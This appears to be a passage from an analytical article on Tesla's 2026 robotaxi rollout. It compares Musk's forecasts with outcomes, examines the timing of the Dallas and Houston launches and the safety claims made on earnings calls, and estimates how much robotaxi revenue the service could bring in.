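The 29 trips that Dallas riders had logged by May 3 came to about $285 in fares. Tesla's market value was $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout*, and much of it depended on the belief that Tesla would soon run a vast robotaxi fleet and sell millions of software subscriptions.

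Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) put the company's value in July at about $1.48 trillion, more than 166 times its expected earnings. That implies expected earnings of about $9 billion a year. At 30 times earnings, a generous price for a carmaker, Tesla would have been worth about $270 billion. Most of the other $1.2 trillion was a bet on businesses that barely existed, mainly robotaxis and a humanoid robot called Optimus.

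A tiny launch can affect Tesla's valuation by changing how likely investors think the robotaxi business is to succeed. If a successful business would be worth $1 trillion, each percentage point they add to its chance of success adds $10 billion to its expected value. One working car in Dallas was some evidence that the software could drive outside Austin, but very little evidence that Tesla could run the thousands of cars that the business's value depends on.

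### Musk's forecasts and the outcomes

| Forecast made | Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | Missed; 1,958 Teslas on the Texas list |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving themselves | Second half of 2026 | Owners must still supervise their cars |
| July 2025 | Half the US population served | End of 2025 | Missed; driverless service only in parts of Texas and Florida |
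| October 2025 | 8 to 10 cities | End of 2025 | Missed; only Austin and the Bay Area were open at the deadline |
| January 2026 | Seven more cities | June 2026 | Missed; five more by July 22, seven by November |
| January 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Texas and Florida have about a sixth of the population |
| April 2026 | "A dozen or so" states | End of 2026 | Two states |

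The 2019 forecast relied mainly on customers' cars, which Tesla planned to turn into robotaxis with a software update. But Musk told investors in April 2026 that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla began fitting in its cars in 2019, cannot run the software for unsupervised driving. Hardware 3 can move data in and out of memory at only an eighth of the rate of its successor.

Regulation doesn't explain why Tesla missed Musk's forecast of reaching half the population. He made the forecast subject to regulatory approval, but Texas required none in 2025, and Tesla did not apply for driverless permits in California. By October 2025, Musk had cut the target to 8 to 10 cities, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's conference call will disappoint the market* (2025), and Tesla missed that target too.

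Of its forecasts, Tesla came closest to meeting the one for seven more cities, which Dallas and Houston counted toward. It reached seven about four months late, if Fort Worth counts separately from Dallas. But this was the easiest target to meet on paper, because a city with one car counts as much as a city with 300.

Tesla will almost certainly not reach a dozen states by the end of December. It would need to open in ten more, and its next announced step, Cybercab rides in Miami from December 10 (Kothari), is in a state it already serves. Musk had said only that he hoped to reach a dozen.

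Musk has predicted Tesla's next step more accurately than the size of the business. In January 2025 he said that paid unsupervised rides would start in Austin that June. The service opened that month, but with monitors in the cars. He also forecast that Cybercab production would begin in April 2026, and it did, though very slowly.

Musk has faced few consequences so far for his missed forecasts. In January 2025 he acknowledged his reputation as "the boy who cried wolf" on driverless cars. A few months earlier, a federal judge had dismissed an investor lawsuit over his self-driving predictions, accepting Tesla's argument that they were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

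### Did Tesla time the launch for its results?

Tesla announced the launch on Saturday, April 18, four days before it reported its first-quarter results. Joann Muller, Axios's transportation correspondent, called the timing interesting and wrote that Tesla no doubt wanted to show investors progress in autonomy.

It is plausible that Tesla timed the launch to precede its quarterly results. A launch on a random date would have only about a 4 percent chance of falling in the four days before results. Tesla also told investors on the Wednesday that it had begun unsupervised rides in both cities, and one car in each was about the minimum needed for that statement to be true.

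A cautious company might also start with one car, whatever the date. Tesla had set itself a June deadline for new cities, so it had a reason to open that spring regardless of the results. Its later milestones show no clear pattern. Cybercab rides began in early September, between two sets of results, and the large Houston expansion came five days after the October results, too late to help with them.

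The motive can't be established without internal records that show when engineers judged each city ready, who chose April 18, and whether anyone moved the date because of the results. No such records are public. If executives held back cars that had been ready for weeks, the timing was harmless publicity, but if they refused engineers' requests for more time, it would be a safety problem.

On the July earnings call, Elluswamy explained why Tesla was opening new cities when it could have put more cars in Austin. According to AllMind's transcript, he said Tesla wanted to "prove to ourselves and to other folks" that its software works in many cities without much effort in each. The "other folks" may well include investors, but this doesn't explain the launch date.

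### The earnings call on April 22

Musk devoted one sentence of his opening remarks to Dallas and Houston. He gave no fleet size, prices or schedule for either city, and spent more time explaining why Tesla was not going faster.

He said validation was limiting expansion because Tesla did not want a single accident or injury. He added that it would not make sense to deploy the service at large scale while Tesla knew of major software improvements that would make it safer. Those improvements were due in version 15 of FSD, which he hoped to have by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Investors could reasonably conclude that the large fleet would have to wait until then.

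Musk did not expect unsupervised driving or Robotaxi revenue to be "super material this year", but thought it would be significant in 2027. A year earlier he had expected robotaxis to matter to Tesla's finances by the middle of 2026.

### Had nobody been hurt?

Musk also told investors that there had been no injuries "with the Unsupervised FSD and Robotaxi expansion". This was probably true of cars without monitors, since the first reported crash of such a car came in May 2026. It would have been false if he meant the whole Robotaxi service, because Tesla's crash reports list minor injuries from two Austin crashes in July 2025, both involving cars with a monitor aboard.

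When a shareholder asked about the recent crash reports to NHTSA, Elluswamy answered that Tesla had "zero incidents, and that's what the NHTSA filing also shows", according to Alvarez's transcript. The public reports showed 15 crashes. His answer is true only for cars without monitors, but the shareholder's question was prompted by reports about cars that had monitors.

Even the narrow claim was weak evidence of safety. If driverless mileage grew 10 percent a week from January, roughly the rate Musk gave in July, the cars had covered about 85,000 miles by the day of the call. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is about one injury crash every 340,000 miles. At that rate, average drivers would have a 78 percent chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash.

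### How analysts and investors reacted

Seth Goldstein of Morningstar approved of the caution, telling Reuters that "the stakes are very high" and that Tesla did not want to risk an incident. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research expected investors to forgive missed targets if Tesla could show in a few markets that the business could grow. By that standard, the Dallas and Houston launches were a reasonable start, but the service had not yet grown in either city.

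Other analysts were less satisfied. William Blair's analysts wrote that the rollout had been "far slower than expected" and found Musk unusually reserved. Barclays noted that Tesla still had only a "nominal number of driverless vehicles". Even Morgan Stanley's analysts, who had been optimistic about Tesla's self-driving plans, found progress slower than investors had expected and thought this limited how far the shares could rise in the near term.

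Tesla's shares were down more than 3 percent on the afternoon after the call, a loss of about $45 billion in market value. Robotaxis were only part of the reason. According to *Tesla postQ snapshot* (Mirajkar, 2026), the shares first rose on better-than-expected earnings, then fell during the call as investors focused on spending and on whether Tesla could deliver its AI and self-driving plans. Tesla had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than $25 billion, roughly triple the 2025 level. Part of that money was for robotaxis, so every delay in the rollout pushes back the return on it.

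### July: more cities, few cars

Three months later, Tesla reported driverless service in six cities in Texas and Florida. Customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis since 2025, but only 15 percent of those miles were without a monitor.

On the July 22 call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked why Tesla kept adding cities when its cars still seemed to number in the dozens. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said Tesla wanted to fix software and operating problems in a small fleet before deploying a large one. This is sensible and fits the trouble riders had in Dallas and Houston. Musk added that the Cybercab is a new design, so Tesla had to collect driving data specific to it before putting many on the road. Moravy said regulations differ by city and state, so Tesla had to meet each set in turn. That can't explain much in Texas, where state law bars cities from regulating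 self-driving cars.

In his opening remarks, Musk had given a broader reason for going slowly, which was the fear of hurting someone. If Tesla injured even one person, he said, it would be "worldwide headline news" and regulators would clamp down at once. Later in the call he described the remaining work as a "march of nines" toward cars that are 99.999999 percent reliable. Each added nine means a tenth as many failures. Musk didn't say what he was counting, but if he meant miles, that figure would mean one failure every 100 million miles, close to the rate of road deaths in the US. Tesla's driverless cars had covered less than half a million miles, too few to measure reliability that high.

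Barclays had written earlier in July that Tesla's supposed advantage over Waymo was its ability to grow faster, yet many investors saw it as "somewhat 'slow'". At one point the day after the call, Tesla's shares were down 9.8 percent, which cut its market value by more than $140 billion to about $1.3 trillion. S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* put the drop at 13 percent and attributed it to weak earnings and low cash.

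The fall came even though Tesla had delivered 480,126 vehicles in the quarter, above forecasts of about 406,600, as Quartz (2026) reported. But its operating margin had dropped to 1.4 percent from 4.1 percent a year earlier, according to Axios' *Tesla's push into AI and robotics is proving costly* (2026). As in April, it is impossible to separate disappointment with the robotaxis from worry about the cost of building them.

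### When Tesla now expects the money

Tesla's October results showed operating profit down 56 percent from a year earlier, on flat revenue of $28.05 billion, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*. On the earnings call, Musk gave more specific dates for when robotaxis would affect the finances. He expected a noticeable effect in the second quarter of 2027 and a bigger one in the third or fourth, according to AlphaSense's summary of the call, *Tesla Inc Earnings*.

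| Forecast made | When robotaxi income will matter | When owners can use unsupervised FSD |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Middle of 2026 | – |
| July 2025 | – | End of 2025, in some areas |
| April 2026 | 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027, more later that year | Around the second quarter of 2027 |

The forecast date for income slipped by about a year in the 18 months between the first and last forecasts, so it ended up about six months closer. The date for customers' cars was five months away in July 2025 and still at least five months away in October 2026.

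Tesla also expects some owners to be able to add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. In July 2025, Musk had said "confidently" that this would happen in 2026. Owners of cars with Hardware 3 don't know whether they will be included. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a question about free upgrades for these owners, although the question ranked fifth among those shareholders submitted.

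Tesla may deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of 2026, but those buyers would not be able to use them yet, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026). The company expects to own most of the Cybercab fleet, a costly change from its 2019 plan, in which customers would have paid for the cars.

The new income forecast is more believable than the earlier ones because the mileage has been growing. In July, Musk put the growth at more than 10 percent a week, and Elluswamy expected a similar pace for the rest of the year. Over the next 13 weeks, total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 to 3.3 million, or about 18 percent a week. By early December the fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day, nearly triple the figure six weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Waymo's average daily mileage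 in the spring was seven times Tesla's in its best week of October and about 2.4 times Tesla's in early December, though Waymo has probably grown since the spring.

The income is still tiny. If Tesla carried passengers for half of those 230,000 miles and charged the $2.28 a mile that Dallas riders paid in the spring, it would take in about $100 million a year, or 0.1 percent of its revenue. If mileage grew 18 percent a week, it would increase tenfold by mid-March and a hundredfold by mid-June.

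The tenfold increase would bring robotaxis to about 1 percent of revenue and require roughly 12,000 cars, each driving as far as one of Waymo's. Tesla's Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year at full capacity, according to 苏, so Tesla could have 12,000 by spring, though it had registered fewer than 2,000 vehicles in the state. The hundredfold increase would require about 120,000 cars, nearly a year of Cybercab production at full capacity, so growth would have to slow well before June. Robotaxis could therefore realistically be "noticeable" in the second quarter if that means around 1 percent of revenue, but they could not account for a tenth of revenue by then.

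Profit is harder to predict. Tesla told investors it saw a way to reach its target of $0.30 per paid mile, apparently the cost of running the service, but it has not published the current figure.
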